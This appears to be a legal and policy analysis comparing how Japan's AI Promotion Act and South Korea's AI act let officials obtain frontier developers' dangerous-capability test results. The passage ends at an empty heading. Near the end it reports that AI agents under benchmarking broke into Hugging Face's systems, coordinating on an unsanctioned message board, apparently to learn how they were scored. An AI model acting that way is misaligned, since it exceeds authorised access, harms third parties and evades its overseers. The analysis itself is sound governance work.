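Article 16 applies to the national government as a whole, so a ministry could rely on it without going through the headquarters. It requires the government to collect information on trends in the development and use of AI in Japan and abroad. The government must also analyse cases in which people infringed citizens' rights and interests by developing or using AI for wrongful purposes or with inappropriate methods, and carry out other research that helps to promote AI. Based on the results, the government gives guidance, advice and information to companies and others.

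There is a good argument that findings about AI capabilities count as "trends". What the newest models can do is among the trends in AI development that matter most to a government, and the wording does not require any harm to be involved. On 24 April 2025 the lower house's cabinet committee also attached a resolution to the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), which told the government to keep gathering the latest knowledge on responding to AI risks. Such resolutions are not legally binding, but ministers normally promise to respect them.

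The Cabinet Office's note describes a more modest kind of trend collection, giving the example of questionnaires on the state of research and on how public bodies and companies use AI. The government could use a questionnaire to ask developers whether any of their models had broken into a network without help, but a survey of how many firms use chatbots would not reveal such break-ins.

The opposing view is that Article 16 applies only after someone's rights have been infringed. This is clearly correct for the clause on cases, whose Japanese text refers to infringements that have occurred. The Cabinet Office's note also describes an investigation once a case has arisen. The clause seems to come from *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the interim report of the government's expert panels, which proposed that the state investigate serious incidents and publicise what it learned.

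A successful attack on a closed test network infringes nobody's rights, and the developer has no wrongful purpose. The cyber example in the Cabinet Office's note is a developer that deliberately trains a model on virus-writing data so that people without expertise can make malware, which is nearly the opposite of a company testing its own model for dangerous abilities.

The clause that the Diet passed is narrower than what officials had described to the press. On 20 January 2025, they said investigations would cover cases in which criminals might misuse AI for cyberattacks or fraud, as Jiji Press (2025) reported in *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り*. That description could have included the break-in ability before anyone had used it.

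The stricter view therefore fits the clause on cases but not the article as a whole. An official may ask about a test result when collecting information on trends, or under the general phrase, and may advise the company based on its answer. The company can decline either way, so the choice of clause matters less than it would if the law gave officials investigation powers. It may still affect the reply, because a developer will find it much harder to refuse after an AI agent has shut down a hospital's network than when an official is asking about trends.

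Under the committee's resolution, officials requesting information should also respect trade secrets and intellectual property and avoid demanding excessive work or disclosure. A sensible request would cover the test conditions, the number of attempts and successes, and the safeguards added since, but not the model's parameters or the exact method of attack.

### If the company declines

Japan's Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 sets the general rules for administrative guidance. It defines guidance broadly, as a request, recommendation or advice that an authority uses to seek some action from a particular person without ordering it. Authorities under the Act include bodies that a statute places in the Cabinet, such as the AI Strategic Headquarters. Under Article 32, officials must bear in mind that guidance depends on voluntary cooperation, and they must not treat anyone unfavourably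 for refusing. Article 35 requires them to make clear what they want, why, and who is responsible, and normally to put these details in writing if the recipient asks.

If the Cabinet Office learns of the break-in and advises the developer to delay its launch, the developer may launch anyway. Officials are not allowed to retaliate by removing the developer from an unrelated subsidy programme.

Article 3 of the Administrative Procedure Act exempts guidance whose direct purpose is to collect information that an authority needs for its work. A letter asking only for the test logs seems to be exempt, so the developer could not rely on Article 32's ban on unfavourable treatment.

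The developer can still decline, because officials need a statutory power to compel anyone to hand over documents, and the AI Promotion Act contains none. Japanese courts restrained coercive guidance even before the Administrative Procedure Act took effect. In February 1993 the Supreme Court held that the city of Musashino had acted unlawfully by pressing a builder to pay towards local schools, under guidelines that threatened to withhold water from builders who refused. A ministry that threatened a developer to get its test logs would risk a similar ruling.

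Officials could use incentives instead. Under Article 12, the government is to give companies and researchers wider access to large computing facilities and datasets. A ministry could require companies to agree by contract to report dangerous test results before giving them access. This might work for a Japanese start-up that needs public computing power, but an American developer with its own data centres would have little reason to sign.

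### Publishing a company's name

Some law firms say that companies that do not cooperate may face publicity. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says that Article 16 authorises guidance to companies that violate their obligations, and that the government may also disclose relevant information publicly. However, officials can give guidance under Article 16 without a violation. The Oh-Ebashi article, as republished by Mondaq, more cautiously warns that companies that fail to cooperate may receive guidance or recommendations, and attributes the idea of publicity to policy discussions.

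No article of the AI Promotion Act mentions publishing companies' names. The idea goes back at least to a press briefing on 20 January 2025. Officials told Jiji Press that the government would investigate malicious cases that existing laws could not deal with, give the company involved guidance, and then be able to publish its name. They also said that the bill would contain no penalties or improvement orders.

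The Act as passed gives the government no express power to publish names. But in April 2025, while the bill was still before the Diet, Fukuoka thought the government might name malicious operators under Article 16 to protect the public. He was presumably thinking of the article's closing words, which let the government provide information to companies "and other people" and take "other necessary measures". The Cabinet Office's note on those words mentions warnings about cases that might infringe people's rights, but doesn't mention publishing names.

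The claim that officials can name companies therefore rests on general wording and the government's stated intent. That is probably enough when the purpose is to warn the public. In 1996 the health ministry announced that radish sprouts might have caused a mass outbreak of food poisoning. The Tokyo High Court accepted in 2003 that the ministry had not needed a specific statutory power to do this, but it awarded growers damages because of how the ministry made the announcement. Naming a company to punish it for ignoring advice is harder to defend, because Article 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act arguably forbids it.

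Publicly naming companies is also poorly suited to findings about what a model can do. When a company sells a tool for defrauding pensioners, publishing its name warns possible victims. But if a developer has only refused to discuss its cyber tests, officials do not know whether there is anything to warn about, and naming the developer would look like punishment. If officials do know that the model can take over a network, criminals would learn from an announcement which model to try to obtain.

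In its resolution, the lower-house committee asked the government to study effective measures against companies that ignore guidance or advice on matters that could create serious risks, and to act on the results. This request suggests that the committee did not consider the existing tools, including naming companies, sufficient.

### What the guidelines ask developers to share

Two sets of guidelines describe what officials expect of companies. The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted the guidelines required by Article 13 on 19 December 2025. The older AI Guidelines for Business are now in version 1.2, dated 31 March 2026. One Asia Lawyers (2026), in *日本の AI 法制*, warn companies against doing nothing merely because the act has no penalties, since these documents set the practical standard of conduct.

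For capability findings, the main reference point is the Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 along with a set of principles. Article 13 ties its guidelines to the purpose of international norms, and the Cabinet Office's note cites the Hiroshima principles and code as existing examples. The code asks developers of advanced AI to work towards sharing information responsibly and reporting incidents. It lists evaluation reports, security and safety risks, and dangerous capabilities, intended or not. The first edition of the AI Guidelines for Business, published in April 2024, incorporated the Hiroshima principles for companies working with advanced AI.

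The break-in ability clearly belongs on that list. Japan's voluntary rules therefore mention dangerous capabilities more directly than Article 32 of the Korean act, which requires developers to deal with risks. But the Hiroshima code doesn't specify which office should receive a report, what it must contain or when it is due. Developers are to share information where appropriate, and the audience can be government, industry, civil society or academia. A developer that told two competitors about the break-in at an industry meeting, but told no official, could say it had followed the code.

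The government did not plan to make the Article 13 guidelines compulsory. In its note, the Cabinet Office argues that non-binding guidelines are an acceptable response to international norms, because those norms do not necessarily require governments to impose binding rules on their citizens.

### The argument over penalties

The government knew that many people wanted stricter rules. In a 2023 KPMG survey quoted in the Cabinet Office's outline of the bill, 77% of respondents in Japan thought AI needed regulation, compared with 67% in the United States. Only 13% in Japan thought existing rules made AI safe to use. Officials treated this anxiety partly as an obstacle to growth. The Cabinet Office's note cites a 2024 poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI were more hopeful than worried about its spread, while about 70% of those who had not used it were more worried than hopeful.

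According to Fukuoka's summary, the expert panels proposed combining laws with guidelines, respecting companies' initiative and legislating only where voluntary efforts could not be expected to deal with a risk. The Future of Privacy Forum connects the act with "agile governance", the idea that rigid rules made in advance soon become obsolete in a fast-moving field and may hinder innovation.

Fukuoka adds that penalties could discourage useful work, and that one law cannot sensibly regulate every use of AI. He would rather regulate medical AI under the law on medicines and medical devices, and vehicle AI under the law on road vehicles, because specialised laws can balance the interests in each field more precisely. He therefore rejects the criticism that the lack of penalties makes the act ineffective, but concedes that some of the specialised laws have not caught up with AI.

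His answer to the critics is persuasive for a self-driving car but much less so for the network break-in. A general-purpose model on a test network does not belong to any regulated sector, and Japan's law against unauthorised computer access would not apply to a company attacking its own network. The panels' test for when to legislate also supports regulation here, because voluntary effort is unreliable when a developer expects a finding to delay its launch and so has an obvious reason not to report it. The Diet could require a short confidential notice of specified dangerous abilities, with a penalty for concealing them, without changing the rest of the act.

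Supporters of the present law can fairly argue that companies may tell a friendly official more than they would write on a compulsory form, and that a penalty could discourage testing. These are reasons to design a narrow duty carefully, but they don't help an official when a company ignores a letter.

The act's supplementary provisions require the government to review how the law is working, taking account of international trends and social and economic changes, and to take any measures it finds necessary. They set no date for the review, whereas Japan's privacy law, Fukuoka notes, is reviewed every three years. According to the Cabinet Office's note, the government is to consider its response under this clause, including legislation, if a risk that was not yet apparent in 2025 appears or seems likely to appear.

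The lower-house committee wanted those options to include stricter regulation for greater risks, if existing laws and guidelines could not handle a new danger. According to One Asia Lawyers, the second AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet approved on 14 July 2026, commits the government to active and constant review of the system, including the act itself.

The break-in result would be good evidence for such a review because it shows a likely risk before anyone has been harmed. But officials would depend on developers to volunteer it. If the companies with the most worrying results are also the least willing to answer, officials will see mostly reassuring evidence and could conclude that the act needs no change.

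## Japan: how information requests and voluntary reports have worked in practice

The Japanese government has publicly asked two named companies to change their AI products: OpenAI in October 2025 and X in January 2026. Both requests concerned videos or images that people could already see online. In 2026 officials turned to the dangers of the newest models, including cyberattacks, but there is no public sign that any developer has given them the results of a particular test.

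| Date | Company | Who asked | Subject | Harm or capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2025 | OpenAI | Cabinet Office | Sora 2 videos that copied anime characters | Harm already done |
| Announced 16 January 2026 | X | Cabinet Office | Sexualised images of real people made with Grok | Harm already done |
| Before 18 November 2026 | Unnamed companies | Government, under Article 16 | Unpublished | Unknown |
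| 11 November 2026 | Six developers | Cabinet Office working group | Views on serious AI risks, including cyberattacks | Capability, in general terms |

### OpenAI and Sora 2

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which turns written instructions into short videos with sound. Users soon made videos full of Japanese anime characters. The Cabinet Office asked OpenAI on 6 October to prevent copyright infringement, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025), and Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for intellectual property strategy, disclosed the request four days later.

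The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, gave more detail on television on 12 October. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the government wanted OpenAI to get permission before using characters, instead of waiting for their owners to object. The government also asked OpenAI to give owners a way to request deletion, and Taira said owners should receive payment when their characters appear.

Officials do not seem to have relied on the AI Promotion Act. According to The Decoder, Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer and ruling-party politician, suggested that the government could invoke Article 16, the provision on investigations and advice, if the violations continued. His suggestion would have made little sense if the Cabinet Office had already invoked it. According to heise's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos*, officials could have asked OpenAI to explain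 Sora 2's basic specifications, its filters and its handling of deletion requests. The government would have learned more about the system from the answers than from demanding a different copyright policy.

OpenAI had not replied publicly when heise published its article. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced on 3 October, three days before the Cabinet Office made its request, that rights holders would get more control over their characters, under a system closer to the permission model that Japan wanted. The request therefore cannot have caused that decision, although earlier complaints from Japan may have contributed. In late October an association of Japanese content companies was still asking OpenAI to stop using its members' works without permission.

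### X and Grok

The second, more serious case involved X, whose users were asking its AI tool, Grok, to alter photographs of real people into sexual images. On 16 January 2026 Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said the Cabinet Office had called on X to act. According to Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026), which carried a Kyodo News report, officials also asked X to report its plan for dealing with the problem. They might issue guidance under the AI law if they saw no improvement.

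Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reports that Onoda said X had not yet responded to the Cabinet Office, and that she raised the possibility of legal measures. X said publicly that it removed child sexual abuse material and non-consensual nudity. Earlier that week it had announced limits on editing images of real people, but several governments were pressing it at the time, and Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok. Japan's request may have added to the pressure, but it seems unlikely to have been decisive.

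The request for a plan is the closest that either case came to an information request, but it concerned X's next steps, not what Grok's developers had learned from testing. If testers had noticed before release that Grok would edit a photograph to undress a stranger, that would have been a capability finding.

The Cabinet Office approached both companies even though they are American. The act has no article on conduct abroad, but Chambers notes that discussions in the Diet made clear that the act should also apply to foreign businesses.

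The Diet had also discussed a case much like Grok's before passing the act. On 27 May 2025 Toshiko Takeya, a member of the upper house, asked whether the bill would help against AI-generated child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent. According to 国会まるごとナビ's *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか* (2025), a guide to Diet debates, Kiuchi replied that he expected the government to investigate under Article 16 where existing laws were hard to apply and people's rights might be infringed.

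"Might be" matters because it would let investigations begin before an infringement occurs, although Article 16's clause on cases requires one. An official who wanted to ask about the network break-in could quote the minister's answer, but the answer cannot change the text, and the government's advisers have since raised doubts about the article.

### Questions about cyberattacks

During 2026, officials became more interested in what AI models can do. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, relaying a June report from Jiji Press, describes a draft revision of the national AI plan that sought closer cooperation with developers and foreign governments. The drafters were worried about cyberattacks and had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind.

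The best-documented conversation on this subject that autumn took place on 13 October 2026, when the digital policy headquarters of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party questioned Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about attacks that use AI. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), in *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合*, reports that Takuya Hirai, who leads the headquarters, thought it extremely likely that attackers had used AI in recent incidents. A party has no duty to pass what it learns at such a meeting to the ministries that would have to respond.

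In November, the government planned to ask American AI companies for early access to data on software vulnerabilities amid a surge in cyberattacks, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. The government also announced a $63 million cybersecurity package. Ofonagoro's (2026) *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* says the package includes a team that uses AI to test systems for weaknesses.

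Data on vulnerabilities would help defenders, but it is different from a finding about what a model can do. Suppose a developer's model finds 40 flaws in software that Japanese hospitals use, and the developer sends officials the list. The hospitals can install patches, but officials still would not know whether the model can combine such flaws to take over a whole network without help, or how often it succeeds. They might guess from the quality of the list that the model is dangerous, but they would need the test result to be sure.

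Officials could learn more from access to the model itself. Google Cloud is offering Japanese agencies, financial institutions and critical infrastructure operators early access to Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, a frontier model with enhanced cyber abilities, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*. The model is meant to help them find and repair flaws, but engineers who use it every day will also learn what it is good at. This may be the most informative kind of voluntary cooperation Japan has received. However, Google decides who gets access and when, and a company is less likely to share a model it is worried about.

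Japan is not known to have asked OpenAI in any of these contacts about its agents' break-in at the company Hugging Face in July 2026, though officials may have asked privately. OpenAI's Japanese arm appeared before a government working group in November, but its presentation is confidential.

### The surveys that some companies declined

The clearest evidence of how voluntary requests work in practice comes from that working group, which the Cabinet Office set up in October 2026 to review the AI Promotion Act and related laws. The group wrote in its draft outline of 18 November that the government had carried out surveys under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026).

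The group did not name the companies or the surveys. At least some of the surveys probably concerned deepfakes, because the government had said it would study deepfakes under Article 16. The admission still matters for capability findings, because if companies decline to answer questions about publicly visible harms, officials have little reason to expect better answers about a test known only inside the company.

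Without the numbers, it's impossible to say how serious the problem is. Two refusals would be a fairly good result for a law without penalties if thirty companies were asked, but a bad one if only four were. Which companies refuse matters even more, because a survey could get answers from 28 firms that build chatbots for shops but not from the two that train frontier models.

At the group's first meeting, on 28 October, some members said that voluntary information gathering worked in some places but not others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), one commenter said that Article 16 presupposes an infringement, and asked whether the government could demand reports when there was only a danger of one. Kiuchi's answer in the Diet had seemed to settle that question. Another comment was that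 industry-specific laws apply close to the point of use, which leaves the development and testing of models without rules.

Companies responded quickly when the group asked for their views. Six developers attended a hearing two weeks after the group's first meeting: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. The Cabinet Office asked how they saw AI risks, including cyberattacks and terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, what they did about those risks, and what rules they thought necessary. The companies had a strong reason to attend because the group was discussing rules that would bind them, whereas a developer that receives a letter about an embarrassing test has a reason not to respond.

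The government has been reasonably quick to send voluntary requests. The Cabinet Office contacted OpenAI six days after Sora 2 came out. The effect of these requests is much harder to establish, because OpenAI and X were also under pressure from others, and neither is known to have given the government technical information in reply. Both cases also began with pictures that millions of users could see and journalists could write about. The public would not see a break-in on a closed test network, so the speed of the Sora 2 request is little evidence of how soon officials would react to one.

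The public record is also skewed, because ministers tend to announce a request when the public is already angry, and a company that privately gives officials a frank account of its cyber tests would probably never appear in the news. Japan's approach could be working better in private than these cases suggest, though the group's admission about the surveys is evidence against the most optimistic version of that view.

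### What the AI safety institute learns

Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) is the public body best placed to understand a finding about an AI system's capabilities, but it has only about 30 full-time and part-time staff. Its British counterpart has roughly 200, and the American institute and the EU's AI Office have 60 each, according to AISI's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (31 March 2026). AISI attributes its small staff to a shortage of AI specialists and the limits on public-sector pay.

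Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) supports the government and does not regulate companies. The Cabinet Office and other ministries set the direction, and AISI develops standards and studies how to evaluate safety. Its description of its role mentions no power to demand models or test results from developers.

Most of the institute's work so far has helped companies test their own systems. It has published guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming, and in September 2025 it released a free evaluation tool with test data. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements. This work is useful, especially for firms that have never tested an AI system. But anyone can download the tool and run it on their own computers, and a company that finds something alarming does not have to tell the institute.

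AISI has also tested models jointly with institutes in other countries. One exercise compared how models behave in different languages, and a later one covered AI agents, including their cyber abilities. The participants mainly wanted to improve their methods, so the results are a poor substitute for a full pre-release assessment of a new model.

The institute lists the ability to run its own evaluations as a future goal. It wants to build facilities for independent testing and use them to assess how people could misuse frontier AI. If a developer had brought it the break-in result in March 2026, the staff could have discussed the method intelligently but would probably have struggled to repeat the test themselves.

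#### The agreement with Anthropic

AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the only agreement with a frontier developer in its annual report. The institute describes the memorandum as covering cooperation towards a trustworthy AI ecosystem and mentions no right to test models before release. Later in the report, it says that the British and American institutes evaluate models together with companies and that Japan needs to explore ways to do the same. This suggests that the memorandum had probably not given it regular access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

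In an urgent proposal of 19 December 2025, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)の機能強化に係る緊急提言*, a Liberal Democratic Party committee argued that the world's AI developers should commission Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) to evaluate frontier models before announcing or releasing them. AISI would work with other public agencies and private organisations until it had the necessary skills. The committee also called for more agreements with leading developers.

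Testing a model directly is attractive because the evaluator does not have to rely on what the developer chooses to disclose. But the developer has to want the evaluation. Companies have worked with the British institute partly because it can find problems that their own teams miss. A much smaller institute in Tokyo would need to offer something similar, perhaps tests in Japanese or on the kinds of equipment that Japanese factories use.

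#### The two AI Basic Plans

The cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan, the national strategy that the act requires, on 23 December 2025, four days after the party's proposal. In the Cabinet Office's English translation (2026), the government promises to immediately expand AISI's staff to about double its size, with the British institute as the benchmark. Doubling a staff of 30 would give AISI 60 people, still less than a third of the British total. AISI's report three months later still describes the expansion as yet to happen. The plan's section on governance does not repeat the party's call for testing before release.

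The first plan's provisions on investigations mostly concern visible harms. The plan commits the government to studying problems such as deepfakes and their effects on people's lives under Article 16. The annual report likewise offers technical support for Article 16 surveys on deepfakes and copyright. The plan's governance section does not instruct officials to ask developers what their models can do.

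The second plan, approved on 14 July 2026, comes much closer to such an instruction. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) says the government will conduct Article 16 studies in a more agile way. It also assigns AISI to collect information on the cybersecurity performance of AI models and evaluate it, which would include their ability to break into a network. The plan still gives the institute no power to obtain that information from a company that refuses.

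It is also unclear where a result would go. Thirteen government bodies and five research organisations take part in AISI's work, and the institute complains that their different rules on handling information and its many layers of management slow decisions. Before sending its test logs, a developer might reasonably ask who would see them. The second plan calls for ways to connect evaluation results to the ministries' rules and operations, and for the AI Strategic Headquarters to bring together information on incidents, technology and evaluations. The government was still planning these arrangements in July, which suggests that no dependable route existed before then.

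### The Hiroshima Process questionnaire

Developers also publish information about themselves by answering a voluntary OECD questionnaire based on the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The OECD opened the questionnaire in February 2025 and published the first 20 sets of answers that April. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI answered, as did Japanese groups including Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. Meta and xAI, the developer of Grok, were not among the thirteen companies that promised at the launch to take part.

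The questionnaire has seven parts. Companies explain how they classify risks, how they test a system before it leaves development, whether they use outside experts, and whether they share information about vulnerabilities, incidents and emerging risks. The code of conduct mentions the dangers that most worry governments, such as offensive cyber abilities, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves.

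However, the questions cover a company's methods, not its findings about a particular model. One is whether the company's published reports include the results of safety evaluations, which at least directs the reader to other documents. The large developers' answers also refer to other documents, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which had already set out how each company tests for dangerous abilities and what it does when it finds them. A reader can learn from an answer that a company runs cyber evaluations, but normally not that a new model had taken over a test network once in fifty attempts.

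The answers can also come much later than a warning to the government would. If a developer updates its answers every April and its model breaks into the test network on 10 May, the next update is eleven months away, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Even in April, it would probably leave out the details to avoid helping attackers. The OECD does not audit the answers, and no official has to read them or respond.

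The questionnaire can still improve information requests. If a company discloses in a published answer that it tests its models on simulated networks, an official can ask for the latest results of those tests. That request is much harder to evade than a general question about cyber risk. Companies in different countries also answer the same questions, so a missing or unusually vague answer stands out.

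At the November hearing, Anthropic Japan proposed that a company's Hiroshima report should count towards any reporting duty in Japanese law, and that countries should accept the same evaluation and report. This would save companies from writing the same document many times. But if Japan accepted the answers in their present form, a developer could meet its legal duty by describing its procedures without mentioning the break-in. The government could accept the public report and also require a confidential annex with the results for each new model.

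### From requests to demands

The working group now favours giving some requests legal force. Its November outline would cover providers of highly capable AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism, or that could behave unexpectedly and cause serious disruption. These companies would have to take safety measures, report serious harm, and respond to government demands for reports. Officials could recommend or order safety measures, and AISI would have a larger role. A company would face penalties for ignoring a demand or an order, but not simply for neglecting safety.

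Shiozaki, who in 2025 had suggested using Article 16 against OpenAI, opened the group's first meeting as a deputy minister in the Cabinet Office. He said the debate could no longer be only about tightening or loosening regulation. The outline reflects that view. It keeps the policy of promoting AI and leaves most risks to existing laws and guidelines, and its drafters want to protect trade secrets and avoid duplicate paperwork.

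The companies at the hearing disagreed about how much they should have to report. Anthropic Japan called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. Google warned against rigid rules and wanted no duties before a product is available. It wanted incident reports mainly for cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops language models, accepted that the government might require reports but wanted them kept to what was necessary and the same rules applied to foreign providers.

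Only Anthropic's proposal would regularly bring the break-in result to the government without an official asking for it, and the result could still arrive almost six months late. Under Google's proposal, the developer would not have to report it. The outline falls between the two. Its duty to report serious harm would not cover a successful test on a closed network, but officials could demand the test records if they feared that serious harm was likely. They would no longer depend on a company's goodwill, although they would still need a reason to suspect that the records existed.

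The outline might not cover some unreleased models. The present act covers anyone who intends to provide AI, but the outline targets companies that provide AI services, including foreign ones whose services have a certain level of use in Japan. A developer with a popular chatbot might have to answer questions about its next model, but a new laboratory with no Japanese users probably would not. The group has not yet proposed a capability threshold, an amount for the penalties or a date for a bill.

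## Four findings traced through both systems

When a model turns out to be able to break into a network, the developer's reporting duties depend mainly on where the model is on sale, how much compute was used to train it and whose network it broke into. South Korea's act clearly requires a report if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and is on sale in Korea. The ministry's draft safety notice would probably also require an incident report if AI agents under test broke into another company's systems. Japan's act does not require a report in any of the situations below.

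The table shows whether each answer is based on the text of the laws and decrees in force, the draft notice (which the ministry could still change), or the company's goodwill.

| Situation | Duty to report, and its trigger | What the government receives, and when | If the company stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: model above 10^26 operations, not offered there | Probably none, because the model has no link to Korea (text) | Whatever the company chooses to send (goodwill) | Nothing (text) |
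| South Korea: same model on sale, no harm yet | Yes, if the model meets all three conditions (text) | Results of assessing and reducing the risk (text), by a date still to be fixed (draft notice) | Possible investigation and order; a fine only for disobeying the order (text) |
| South Korea: model below 10^26 operations | None (text), unless the counting rules take it over the line (draft notice) | Whatever the company chooses to send (goodwill) | Nothing (text) |
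| South Korea: agents under test break into another company's systems | Results file if the model is covered (text); probably an incident report too (draft notice) | First notice within 24 hours, then reports within 7 and 15 days of that notice (draft notice) | Same as for the model on sale (text) |
| Japan: all four situations | None, but officials may ask for information (text) | Whatever the company volunteers or sends in reply, with no deadline (goodwill) | No penalty (text) |

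### A model that nobody in either country can use

An American laboratory finishes training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in March, and its testers find that the model can take over a closed copy of a corporate network without help. The laboratory plans to release the model in the United States in June and has no plans to release it in South Korea or Japan.

The model is above the Korean compute threshold, and the test result is good evidence of a broad and serious risk. But Article 4 requires an effect on the Korean market or Korean users, and this model has no obvious effect on either. If the laboratory sells nothing else in Korea, the text fairly clearly gives the ministry no claim to the result. If it already sells an older chatbot there, the ministry could try to demand results for the new model too. The safety notice could not resolve that dispute, because a ministerial notice cannot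 expand a statute's scope.

The American release might eventually create a link to Korea. If a criminal used the model to attack a Korean hospital, the ministry could argue that the developer's conduct had affected the country. This argument would need a broad reading of "market", because the hospital is not a user of the model. By then, officials would have learned about the model's ability from the attack.

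Japan's act covers unreleased models more easily, but it does not entitle officials to the test result. The Cabinet Office would also need a reason to write to this particular laboratory, and it is unlikely to have heard of a closed test in California.

### The same ability after release

Suppose instead that the testers missed the ability in March and the laboratory put the model on sale in both countries. They discover it on 5 October, before any customer has used the model to attack anyone.

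Korean law now clearly requires a report, assuming the model also uses the most advanced technology. The finding may itself bring the model under Article 32 if the laboratory had honestly concluded before release that the model posed no broad and serious risk.

Under the ministry's September 2025 draft, a laboratory that had already filed with the ministry would have had one month to report a new risk, until 5 November. A laboratory that came under the duty only because of the finding would apparently have had three months from confirming that it was covered, until 5 January. A laboratory that had underestimated its model would therefore get two months longer than one that had judged it correctly. The ministry could fix this by applying the one-month limit to every newly found dangerous ability, whether or not the laboratory had filed before. If the ministry has dropped the 2025 timetable,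 there may be no fixed deadline.

A foreign laboratory may also have to file through a domestic representative, who knows only what head office passes on. A law firm in Seoul could send the ministry a tidy account of the laboratory's risk procedures without having heard about the break-in, and officials would have to notice the omission themselves.

If the laboratory sends nothing, the ministry will normally do little before the grace period ends, and even then it can fine the laboratory only for ignoring an order. The laboratory may worry more about someone else finding the ability than about the ministry. The Korean AI Safety Institute can test the model once it is on sale, but testers can easily miss an ability that appears in only 2% of attempts, and the public version may refuse tasks that the developer's internal version attempts.

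In Japan, reporting is still voluntary, and the laboratory could decline even if the Cabinet Office wrote to it. It would probably take such a letter more seriously than before, because it now has Japanese customers, perhaps including government agencies, and would not want to look evasive.

### A model below the threshold

A rival laboratory with better algorithms gets the same ability from 8 × 10^25 operations and sells its model in both countries.

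Article 32 of the Korean act does not apply to this model, however alarming the test result. The decree is enough to establish this, because the model's total training compute is too far below the threshold for the notice's counting rules to matter.

The rules on high-impact AI do not fill the gap, because companies keep the required records themselves and a business customer has probably never heard of the developer's test. Officials who heard a rumour about the test could ask the developer, but the developer could reply that its model was below the threshold, and officials could disprove that only with the developer's own training logs.

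Japan's act has no compute threshold, so the answer there does not change. An official can quote the same words, "must cooperate", to the developers of both the smaller and the larger model. The law requires very little, but it still covers a dangerous model that its developer trained efficiently. The Japanese working group's November outline keeps this advantage in principle, since it targets highly capable AI that people could misuse.

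### Agents that break into another company

In the situations described so far, the model attacked a network that its developer had built for the purpose. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data, while OpenAI was benchmarking its models' maximum cyber capability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency.

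METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with the research organisation Redwood Research and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). beSpacific (2026) reposted its opening, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, summarised the report under the same title. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

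#### South Korea

The text of Article 32 makes clear that an event like this should lead to an update of the results file if the model is covered. Determining whether OpenAI's models were above 10^26 operations would require its training records.

Whether a separate incident report is required depends on the draft notice. Because the agents went well beyond their task, their actions can more easily be attributed to a malfunction "or similar cause" than those of a model that attacks a test network as instructed. Unauthorised entry into another company's systems also harms that company's property and perhaps its users' privacy, so a risk has materialised. The Korean definition looks broader here than California's loss-of-control clause, which BSA summarises as applying only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury.

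The developer could still dispute the link to Korea. The link would be clear if the agents had entered a Korean company's network, but with a foreign platform, the ministry would probably have to show that the break-in affected Korean users, for example by exposing their accounts.

If the draft had been in force, and the developer had learned of the break-in on 13 July and sent the first notice on 14 July, its report on initial measures would have been due by 21 July and its final report by 29 July. METR's report appeared in late August, after its investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. This supports BSA's complaint that 15 days is too short to establish the cause of a complicated incident. It does not weaken the case for a quick first notice, since the Australian Signals Directorate published a warning about the event on 24 July.

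The ministry might also hear from the victim. South Korea's network law requires online service providers to report an intrusion within 24 hours of learning of it. But a victim may not know that an AI agent was responsible, let alone which developer was testing it.

#### Japan

If the agents harmed somebody in Japan, Japanese officials have a stronger basis for asking the developer about this case than about the others. A test that let agents out onto other companies' systems could count as development by the "inappropriate methods" that Article 16 mentions. The developer could still decline to discuss it.

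Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, have already tried a request of this kind. After the Hugging Face break-in, they wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer their questions, according to Fortune (2026). Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, then asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules. A letter from two opposition legislators is not the same as a request from a government, and the Cabinet Office might do better. But Ryan and Casar had picked the right company and a sensible question, and the event was already public, so they had most of the advantages a Japanese official could hope for.

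### What OpenAI told Australia

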